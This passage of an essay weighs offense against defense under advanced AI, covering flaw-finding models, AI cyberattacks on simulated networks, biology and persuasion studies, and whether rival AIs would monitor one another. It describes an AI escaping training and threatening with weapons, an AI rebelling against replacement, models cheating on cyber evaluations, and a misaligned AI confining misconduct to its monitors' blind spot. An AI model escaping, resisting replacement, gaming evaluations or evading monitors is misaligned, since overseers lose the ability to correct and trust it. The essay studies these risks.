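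Software has a similar pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately. Each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender closes every flaw it finds, so a flaw is open to attack only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't. The expected number of such flaws is

100 × p × (1 − p).

Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. In practice users also have to install the fix, and many don't. If they install only 80% of the fixes, the formula becomes 100 × p × (1 − 0.8p).

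| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Flaws open if users install every fix | Flaws open if users install 80% of fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 21 |

While both sides are bad at searching, they mostly find different flaws, so better tools give the attacker more to use. Once the defender can find nearly everything, little remains for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. This pattern supports Buterin's view that defenders of software could win in the long run, but it also means AI could make computers much less safe before it makes them safer. In the table's middle column, the number of open flaws nearly triples before it falls.

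The right-hand column shows why adoption matters. Improving the search from 0.5 to 0.99 removes 24 of 25 open flaws if installation is perfect, but only 9 of 30 if installation is 80%. In the second case, the defender has already found and fixed nearly all of the 21 flaws that remain, but the fixes have not been installed.

If each side finds 99% of 100 flaws (p = 0.99) and every fix is installed, about one flaw stays open on average, but the chance that at least one is open is 63%, not 1%. To bring that chance down to 1%, each side would have to find 99.99% of the flaws. A system with few open flaws can therefore still be unsafe if one break-in can do unbearable harm.

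The model assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently, but if both use similar AI tools they will probably find many of the same ones, which helps the defender. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. A company that keeps releasing new features may never find most of its flaws, however good its tools become. Finally, the formula above assumes that both sides have equally good tools. If there are 100 flaws and the attacker finds 99% of them while the defender finds only half, about 50 are open to attack. If those rates are reversed, the expected number is half a flaw. Who gets the best AI first may therefore matter more than how good AI eventually becomes.

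In some contests, the defender never gains the advantage, even as both sides add more weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with a 90% chance of hitting it. If the enemy launches 10 missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides fire a hundred times as many, 100 get through. The ship could block every path only by filling the air with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. With swarms of small drones, Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defender might eventually be able to block every path, but they are far from certain. They leave pathogens for later research.

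*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense is very strong, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. When attack is very strong, war is likely but tends to be short. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and any war is large too. A program that only partly strengthened defense could therefore leave both states worse off. That conclusion makes sense for wars from which states recover, but not for a pathogen that could end civilization.

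### Protective tools in an attacker's hands

A defender's work can also help the attacker. When a software company publishes a fix, a skilled reader can compare the old and new versions to learn where the flaw was. Suppose a weak attacker can find 10 of 100 flaws on its own, while the defender finds 99 and a typical user installs 80% of the fixes. The attacker can use about 2 of its own discoveries against that user. If it also studies the published fixes, it learns of roughly 20 flaws that the user hasn't patched. Secret fixes would avoid this, but users would have to accept changes to their computers that nobody outside the company could check.

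Bostrom gives an example from the Cold War. A state could protect its missiles from a nuclear attack by putting them in hardened underground silos. But a state with enough of these missiles to be sure of retaliating might also have had enough to destroy the other side's missiles first, so a buildup meant for defense could frighten the rival into attacking.

Persuasion may favor attackers for another reason. Someone who trains an AI to manipulate people has a simple measure of success, such as whether the target sent the money. An AI that protects people has to distinguish manipulation from honest advice, and people often disagree about which is which. A filter that blocked every persuasive message would also block a doctor's advice to stop smoking.

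Buterin wants d/acc to favor tools that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying. An air filter passes this test because it's hard to hurt anyone with one. AI that finds software flaws and the research behind many vaccines don't pass, because they can also help attackers. The test works best for simple equipment, but the critics' hardest cases involve knowledge and general-purpose AI.

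### Defenses nobody built

Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had prepared a defense against chatbot delusions applies far beyond chatbots. People usually pay for protection after a disaster, but it would be too late to learn from an attack that ended civilization.

Buterin himself supplied some of the best evidence for this. He told 80,000 Hours that theorists agree about cleaning indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light, but that hardly anyone is working to do it everywhere. He thought many useful defenses against disease would need no coercion and at most $5 billion of government money. In his view, Covid stopped being a media event on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Even a pandemic that killed millions of people didn't get filters into most rooms. Defenders against an engineered plague would have to persuade people to pay for protection from something that has never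 happened.

A small saving can be enough to stop people from buying a defense. Bostrom considers an action that saves each person a little money but devastates civilization if half the world takes it, and he thinks half the world might do so to save less than 1% of their income. Skipping a defense that mainly protects strangers is a similar choice. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, 1% is $500, which would buy one or two air purifiers.

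But people do sometimes prepare in time. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily to repair programs that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. They knew the exact date the problem would arrive, and each expected to suffer if its own computers failed. The superpowers also built missile submarines before anyone attacked, because each knew which enemy it feared. People preparing for AI-assisted attacks have no deadline and often no obvious enemy, so Yudkowsky's objection is strong here, although it is about incentives, which governments can change.

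### Strength in one field and weakness in another

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the world can survive attackers having the advantage in one field, since strong defense in others can compensate. His example is the cannon, which made castles useless without clearly making warfare as a whole easier for attackers. An obvious objection is that secure computers don't stop a pathogen. Nuclear weapons also count against his example, because no country can reliably block a large nuclear attack.

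Whether defenses compensate for one another depends on how many of them the attacker has to beat. Suppose there are five independent defenses, each with a 95% chance of holding.

Five defenses protect people well if an attacker must get past all of them. Someone who wants to spread a disease, for example, might have to steal a design, order the materials, make the pathogen, avoid detection and infect people faster than doctors can respond. All five defenses fail together about once in three million attempts.

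If the five defenses protect separate fields, and failure in any one is fatal, the odds are much worse. The chance that all of them hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. That leaves a 23% chance that at least one fails, although each field looks fairly safe. For the overall chance to be 95% again, each defense would need about a 99% chance of holding.

Failures may also coincide, for instance because all five defenses need the same electricity grid. In the extreme case, they all hold or all fail together, and the chance of failure is 5%. If they failed independently, the chance would be 23% when the defenses guard separate fields and an attacker needs to beat only one, but just one in three million when an attacker must beat all five.

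Attackers can also target the field with the weakest defense. If four defenses each hold with probability 0.99 and a fifth with probability 0.79, the average is still 0.95, but an attacker who finds the fifth has a 21% chance of success.

otto.barten and Martin recommend layered defense, often compared to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. They also explain when it breaks down. In their example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires once, and threatens to do so again. Better air filters wouldn't interrupt any of those steps. Buterin's claim is therefore reasonable for a takeover that requires success in many fields, such as one in which the AI also has to build factories and hold territory. It is wrong for a single attack that does enough damage by itself.

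### Changing the balance through policy

Bostrom's general solution is much better policing and much stronger global governance. He imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. He doesn't discuss most of the objections because he considers them well known. Buterin cites the tag as an example of the extreme centralized control he wants to avoid.

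Bostrom also discusses less drastic policies that can change the balance between attack and defense. Governments could let only a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Laboratories could screen the people who work with the most dangerous techniques. Scientists could avoid research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't be worth making bombs easier to build. These steps won't stop every catastrophic technology, but they could make some attacks harder for years while people build better defenses.

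For software, policy could be as important as better AI. With p at 0.99, raising the share of fixes that users install from 80% to 99% cuts the expected number of open flaws from 21 to 2. Automatic updates would achieve much of that increase without any new discovery. Governments could require automatic updates for hospitals and power companies, or use liability, as Buterin suggests, to make owners pay when an AI takes over equipment they neglected.

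The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few trusted actors. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and that concentrating AI creates single points of failure. They also think many defenses belong where an attack would do harm. An AI asked to write a polite email to an employee can't tell whether the sender is a colleague or a thief. But the company's email filter can check the sender's address and the link, whichever AI wrote the message.

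Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good answer to the claim that attackers must benefit most from widely available AI. Email, banking and DNA orders all pass through places where defenders can add checks without controlling everyone's computer. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and to remain a tool that people control. Resilience also works best against attacks that leave enough people and equipment to recover, such as the theft of a payment that a bank can refund. The worst pathogen Bostrom describes might leave nobody to organize a recovery.

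### Human attackers and superintelligent ones

Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario requires only human attackers. AI would make that danger worse if it helped ordinary people do what now takes a rare expert. Even a world with perfectly obedient AI could be vulnerable, because some owners would give it terrible orders. Defenses such as monitoring DNA companies and updating software automatically are most convincing against such people, who have limited time, money and skill.

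A superintelligent attacker would weaken the software model's most reassuring assumption, that the list of flaws is finite and the defender can search all of it. If the attacker invented new kinds of attack, defenders who had fixed 99 flaws out of 100 might learn that there were really 1,000. The legal disadvantage would probably grow too, since an AI that thought thousands of times faster than a judge could finish an attack before anyone obtained a warrant.

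Deterrence might work better against an AI than against a fanatic, because an AI that wants to achieve something has a future to lose. It would work less well if the AI expected people to shut it down anyway. otto.barten and Martin cite the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may have to rebel as soon as it has any chance of winning. Such an AI could attack while it was still about as capable as people, perhaps by hacking power grids and blackmailing officials. That would be dangerous, but defenders could plausibly win and would learn from the attempt.

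Seth Herd, who commented on otto.barten and Martin's essay, thinks their defenses could work against human-level AI but not against one that plans and invents at a truly superhuman level. He expects the defenses to provide between months and years of safety, which he thinks might be crucial. He considers existing nuclear weapons the greatest danger. An AI wouldn't have to invent or build anything to use them, and might only have to deceive the people who control them. Herd recommends Steven Byrnes's essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022).

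The most hopeful reply is that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, as Millidge expects. Defenders with slightly weaker AIs could then make up the difference if they held most of the world's computers, factories and weapons. They would also need AIs that stayed loyal to them, because otherwise those computers and weapons would strengthen the attacker.

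## What cybersecurity, biology and persuasion show so far

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws predicts that better search tools will help attackers at first and defenders later. By December 2026, researchers had tested AI many times in both cyberattack and cyberdefense, because they can build a copy of a company's network and let an AI attack it without harming anyone. There is much less evidence about biology and persuasion. Researchers can't release a dangerous virus to test air filters, and people in persuasion experiments know they are being studied.

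### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, built a practice network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. An attacker who already has access must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

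AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, in 3 of 10. A model that finishes 3 times in only 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes real improvement more likely.

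Both networks were easy targets because their designers had planted weaknesses, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction failed the first time AISI used the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity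 simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%, because a model with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

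The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software but had no security staff, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A setup mistake also let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. The network was small and entirely on the fictional company's premises, whereas most real organizations rely partly on cloud services.

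The absence of security staff may matter most. Fifteen hours is long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected computers, but AISI didn't measure whether one would. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organization or evade a capable security team.

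The result is more worrying for other reasons. Haigh pointed out that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, and Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. AISI regards its results as a minimum because the models could do better with a bigger budget or a human partner.

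In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut in a test may get a score that overstates its skill at the intended task, although real attackers take shortcuts too.

### The pace of improvement

To measure progress, AISI estimates how long each of its smaller hacking tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year.

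Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell how much better, because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had also limited how much text the models could process on each task, to keep the results comparable with those of older models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models continue a long-term trend and aren't a sudden jump. It cites an early 2025 forecast that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, and the forecast was roughly right. This is a reasonable warning against treating every new record as a break from the past. But the example comes from ordinary programming, and it doesn't explain why AISI, which had been tracking hacking for three years, expected Zero Energy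 to last longer. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as finding no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

How far an AI agent gets in a cyberattack depends on the money spent running it as well as the quality of the model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the computing power used per attempt, with no plateau. Attackers and defenders with more money can therefore get further with the same model.

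### AI that finds and repairs flaws

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether AI could protect software that many people depend on. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems that searched 54 million lines of code for flaws the organizers had planted. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinals a year earlier. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted, and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost per task was about $152.

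These results are encouraging, and they came from models much weaker than those of late 2026. But the systems left 11 of the planted flaws they found without a working repair, and an attacker doesn't need to repair anything. Planted flaws may also be easier to recognize than flaws that have survived for years in widely used code.

Defenders may not need the best model to benefit. AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and each found something worth fixing. AISI's staff are unusually skilled, though, and could probably separate real problems from false alarms more easily than a small company could.

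AI companies have also tried to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model only to a limited group of defensive partners through Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). Epoch AI puts the initiative's size at more than $100 million. OpenAI similarly reserved GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities for trusted organizations and made the public version refuse advanced requests.

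The reasoning fits the software-flaw model, in which few flaws stay open if the defender's tools are much better than the attacker's. The supplier of a popular web browser can use early access through Project Glasswing to protect everyone who installs the next update. But early access for suppliers doesn't help much with weaknesses inside a particular organization, such as an old account that nobody closed. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarizes the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026, in which 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways: attackers exploited a public-facing application, sent deceptive emails, misused a valid account or exploited a remote service.

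Restricted access also lets a company decide who counts as a defender. The protection depends on a few firms staying ahead and choosing their partners well, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants a future of many balanced actors.

Skeptics question whether these models are as dangerous as claimed. Epoch AI mentions their argument that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch didn't cause a catastrophe. The NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents gives this some support. It fell from 204 to 80 in the year to August 2026, although the NCSC may not have classified incidents in exactly the same way in both years.

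That year ended just before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. By December, according to The Jakarta Post, separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. OpenAI's own agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. So the absence of a catastrophe shows that the ability to attack doesn't lead directly to mass damage, but it doesn't show that defenses are holding everywhere.

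### Fixes that nobody has installed

Many organizations are slow to install fixes. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days after a fix became available to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 8% were still open after a year. Its 2025 report found that organizations fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws in devices that connect them to the internet, such as firewalls, during the year.

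Attackers exploit software flaws faster than organizations fix them. The security company Mandiant found that, for flaws first exploited in 2023, the first attack came an average of five days after a fix was released, down from 63 days in 2018–19. An organization that fixes half of its remaining flaws every 55 days would have fixed only about 6% of them after five days.

Even a fast search for flaws won't protect a hospital that waits until the summer to update its computers. Haigh now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours. He also recommends disconnecting old systems that nobody can update, and admits that none of this advice is new.

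### The adaptation buffer

Early access helps defenders only until attackers get something comparable. In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to prepare between a few companies reaching a new ability and almost anyone being able to have it. For hacking, the length of the buffer depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up.

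In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The best open-weight model at the time of testing, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

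Other measurements give similar answers, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached that estimate for GLM-5.3 by combining several tests at Epoch AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of another Chinese model, found that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But it reached step 17 on average, close to the result for Opus 4.6 five months earlier, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 reached the most serious level in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average.

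The gap therefore seems larger for the hardest work than for the average task. That helps defenders, since the hardest attacks are probably the ones that would get through a well-run organization's protection. It helps them less if one success in ten is enough, because an attacker with a free model can try again. AISI estimates that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

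Four to seven months is not long when organizations take 55 days to install half of their urgent fixes. If they kept closing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, about 22% would still be open after four months and about 7% after seven.

| Time left after someone finds and repairs the flaw | Share of users protected |
| --- | --- |
| 2 months | 53% |
| 4 months | 78% |
| 7 months | 93% |

If defenders spend the first two months of a four-month buffer finding flaws and writing fixes, nearly half of users will still be exposed when the open-weight models catch up. These figures are a little optimistic, because the last few organizations take much longer than the pattern predicts. But if automatic updates cut the 55 days to 14, about 95% of users would be protected in the remaining two months.

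The buffer also keeps restarting, because the leading companies release a stronger model before defenders have finished adapting to the last one. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra in 2027. Defenders who always stayed four months ahead would be in a good position, but only if they used each new model promptly. Only organizations with access get the full four months.

### What AI adds to a novice's biology

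The best experiment on AI and biological risk so far is by Hong and colleagues (2026). Between June and August 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them harmless tasks that together resembled the work of a virus laboratory. One group could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other had only the internet. The researchers who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

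AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the central series of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, although chance could plausibly explain the difference. After combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

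This is evidence that a chatbot didn't turn novices into virologists in 2025. Lab work involves skills that are hard to learn from text, such as noticing that a sample looks wrong. But so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who might gain more from expert advice because they already know how to carry it out.

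The models have improved a good deal since then, but no comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared. Most of the available evidence comes from the developers' own tests. Before releasing its two open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as good at biology as possible. These versions answered long written questions well but fell far short of experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. In June 2026 Anthropic reached the more worrying conclusion that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups, though not enough to cross the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

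Anthropic has a stake in the results of its own tests, but it would be odd for a company to exaggerate a danger that makes its product harder to sell. The two findings are also compatible, because a model may be of little use to a beginner who can't keep cells alive but quite useful to a team with a laboratory and years of training.

One possible protection is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins and left most of their other abilities intact. But the protection didn't necessarily last if someone trained the model further.

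### Clean air and early warning

Buterin guessed that ventilation, filters and germicidal lamps could together cut the spread of a disease by a factor of four. Some studies have found effects about that large. During a measles epidemic in 1941, some schools near Philadelphia had ultraviolet lamps that killed germs in the air above the children's heads. About 13% of the children who weren't immune caught measles there, compared with 54% in classrooms without lamps. Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared Covid infections in more than 10,000 Italian classrooms, 316 of which had mechanical ventilation. Students in the ventilated rooms had at least a 74% lower risk, nearly a fourfold reduction. The study didn't assign ventilation at random, so the schools that had it may have differed in other ways.

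Newer lamps use a wavelength called far-UVC, which appears safer for skin and eyes, so people can stay in the room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber, and the lamps reduced the number in the air by 98% within minutes.

Trials in everyday settings have shown weaker results. Researchers repeated the school experiment in other places during the 1940s and 1950s and mostly found little benefit, probably because the children also met on buses and at home. In a randomized trial in four Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found that ultraviolet lamps didn't significantly reduce respiratory infections on the main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested about 12% fewer infections.

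Effective lamps could still produce weak results like these if little transmission happens where they shine. If they cut transmission fourfold there, but only 16% of transmission happens there, the total falls by 12%. A share that low is possible because residents catch infections from staff and from each other in rooms without lamps. This agrees with the earlier calculation about measles, in which small gaps in coverage removed most of the protection. A successful program would have to reach buses, homes and restaurants as well as classrooms.

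Adoption has been slow even when people had strong reasons to hurry. In a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in early 2022, two years into the pandemic, 38.5% of American public schools had replaced or upgraded their ventilation systems, and only 28% were using high-quality portable filters in classrooms. Opening doors and windows was much more common. By then, Congress had given schools about $190 billion in relief money that they could spend on improving air quality.

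There has been more technical progress on detecting unfamiliar viruses, another of Buterin's aims. Tan and colleagues (2024) developed a laboratory test that reads all the genetic material in a sample and can return results within a day. It detected about 94% of the respiratory infections that standard tests found. The test needs trained staff and expensive machines, so it is still far from a device a school could put on a wall.

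American health officials have shown how much time early detection can save. Between September 2021 and January 2022, they tested volunteers arriving at several airports and found two new forms of the Omicron variant 7 days and 43 days before anyone else in the country reported them. If cases doubled every five days, an outbreak would grow almost 400-fold in 43 days. But the program tested for Covid first and studied only the positive samples more closely, so it would have missed an unrelated virus. Testing arriving travelers at a few airports also couldn't have caught an outbreak that started inside the country.

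### AI against expert persuaders

In a June 2026 preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which is better evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion on a questionnaire.

An earlier study by Hackenburg and others at AISI, published in Science in December 2025, helps explain where this ability comes from. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person had less effect. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive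 also made those claims less accurate.

That result supports the critics' view that persuasion favors attackers. Someone who wants to mislead people can use any claim that works, while an honest persuader has to drop the false ones.

AI persuasion can also help defenders. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that facts hardly affect such beliefs.

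Costello and colleagues later tested whether AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, with more than 2,700 Americans who were unsure about one. An AI with its safeguards removed was about as good at strengthening the belief as at weakening it. A second conversation could correct the damage, and telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. So accuracy helps the honest side, but only if people talk to an honest AI, and those who have just been persuaded may see no reason to look for one.

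People in all these experiments had agreed to have a conversation. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to get people's attention and then compete with their friends, the news and the other side's arguments. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American elections and estimated that campaign contact had no effect, on average, on whom people voted for in a general election. Even a persuader with three times a very small effect may still have a small one. An AI that talks with someone every day for years might be much more persuasive, which a short experiment can't measure.

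Community Notes, Buterin's favorite example of information defense, has had a more realistic test because it runs on a real social network. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received a note on X with similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared on a post, people reposted it 46% less than they otherwise would have. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened by the time the note arrived.

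The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas studied 1.76 million Community Notes written on X between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90% never appeared to readers, usually because too few people with different views had rated them. Requiring those ratings keeps any single faction from controlling the system, but it also holds back most notes. In 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes, which could speed up the writing, but people still have to rate them, and rating is the slowest step.

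### The three fields compared

None of this evidence comes from a test with a superintelligent attacker. Most of the experiments also used a fixed defense or an attacker who didn't adapt, so they can't show how a long contest between the two would go.

| Field | Attack | Defense | Speed of deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | AI took over a well-secured simulated network in every completed run, with no staff defending it | AI found 86% of planted flaws and repaired 68% in 2025, and later models are stronger | About 55 days to install half of urgent fixes; open-weight models follow in 4 to 7 months |
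| Biology | No significant help for novices in 2025; developers report more help for skilled groups in 2026 | Clean air can cut infections about fourfold in a room, but much less where people also meet elsewhere | 28% of American public schools used good portable filters in classrooms two years into Covid |
| Persuasion | AI beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much as canvassers | AI can weaken false beliefs for at least two months; notes cut later reposts by 46% | About three-quarters of reposts happen before a note appears |

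## Whether rival AI systems would check one another

AI will do much of the defending in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion, so people need a way to tell whether it is secretly working against them. Drexler and Brin both suggest having other AIs watch it. How much safer this makes people depends on whether those AIs would notice misconduct and report it.

### The case for informers

AIs from different developers might go wrong in different ways. Suppose one AI secretly wants to fill the world with its own data centers, and a rival AI has some other secret goal. If the first took over, the second would get nothing, so it has a reason to warn people even though it isn't loyal to them either. AIs could therefore check one another without any of them being good, as long as they want different things.

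Rewards would give AI systems another reason to report one another. Brin would reward informers with computing power, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a pool of bounties. For example, an agent that noticed sellers taking turns to win bids could report the pattern and collect a bounty if an overseer confirmed it. Informers wouldn't need to catch every offense, because a fair chance of exposure can be enough to deter offenders.

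Informers also need protection from the agents they report. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a scheme that uses cryptography to show that a report came from a member of a group without revealing which one. The reward goes to an anonymous address once the overseer verifies the report. An agent in a plot has to report it before the others carry it out, so that the agent can't profit from both the plot and the confession.

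Large conspiracies look fragile under such rules. If ten AIs plot together and each has an independent 20% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. An AI that expects another to inform also has a reason to inform first. Competition authorities use this incentive against price-fixing, where the first company to confess usually escapes punishment.

But the 89% assumes that the ten AIs decide independently. If they reason so similarly that either all of them inform or none do, the chance falls back to 20%.

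### Three monitors with one blind spot

Abram Demski raised this problem in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin. He argued that even if there were thousands of leading AI companies, they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Their AIs could then have the same faults.

Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of problems. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of problems get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, the 5% of problems in that blind spot get past all three. Their other misses rarely coincide, so the total stays at about 5%, fifty times the rate with independent misses.

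| Share of each monitor's misses that comes from a shared blind spot | Problems that three monitors all miss | Problems that ten monitors all miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | One in ten billion |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Half | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Even a small shared blind spot removes most of the benefit of extra monitors. The table also assumes that problems occur at random. A misaligned AI that learned what its monitors overlook could keep all its misconduct inside the blind spot, and they might never catch it.

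*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a formula for groups of agents with partly shared errors. By this formula, a group of eleven agents that are each wrong 5% of the time would be wrong almost 5% of the time if the correlation between their errors were 0.99, hardly better than one agent. The paper nevertheless concludes that the group could be wrong only 3.4 times in a million at that correlation.

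### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for guessing. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

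Choosing models from different developers only slightly reduced how often their errors matched. After Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy and other factors, models from the same company agreed on their errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models agreed more, even when their developers and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models. Using the strongest rival models to check one another may therefore mean using the models that are most alike.

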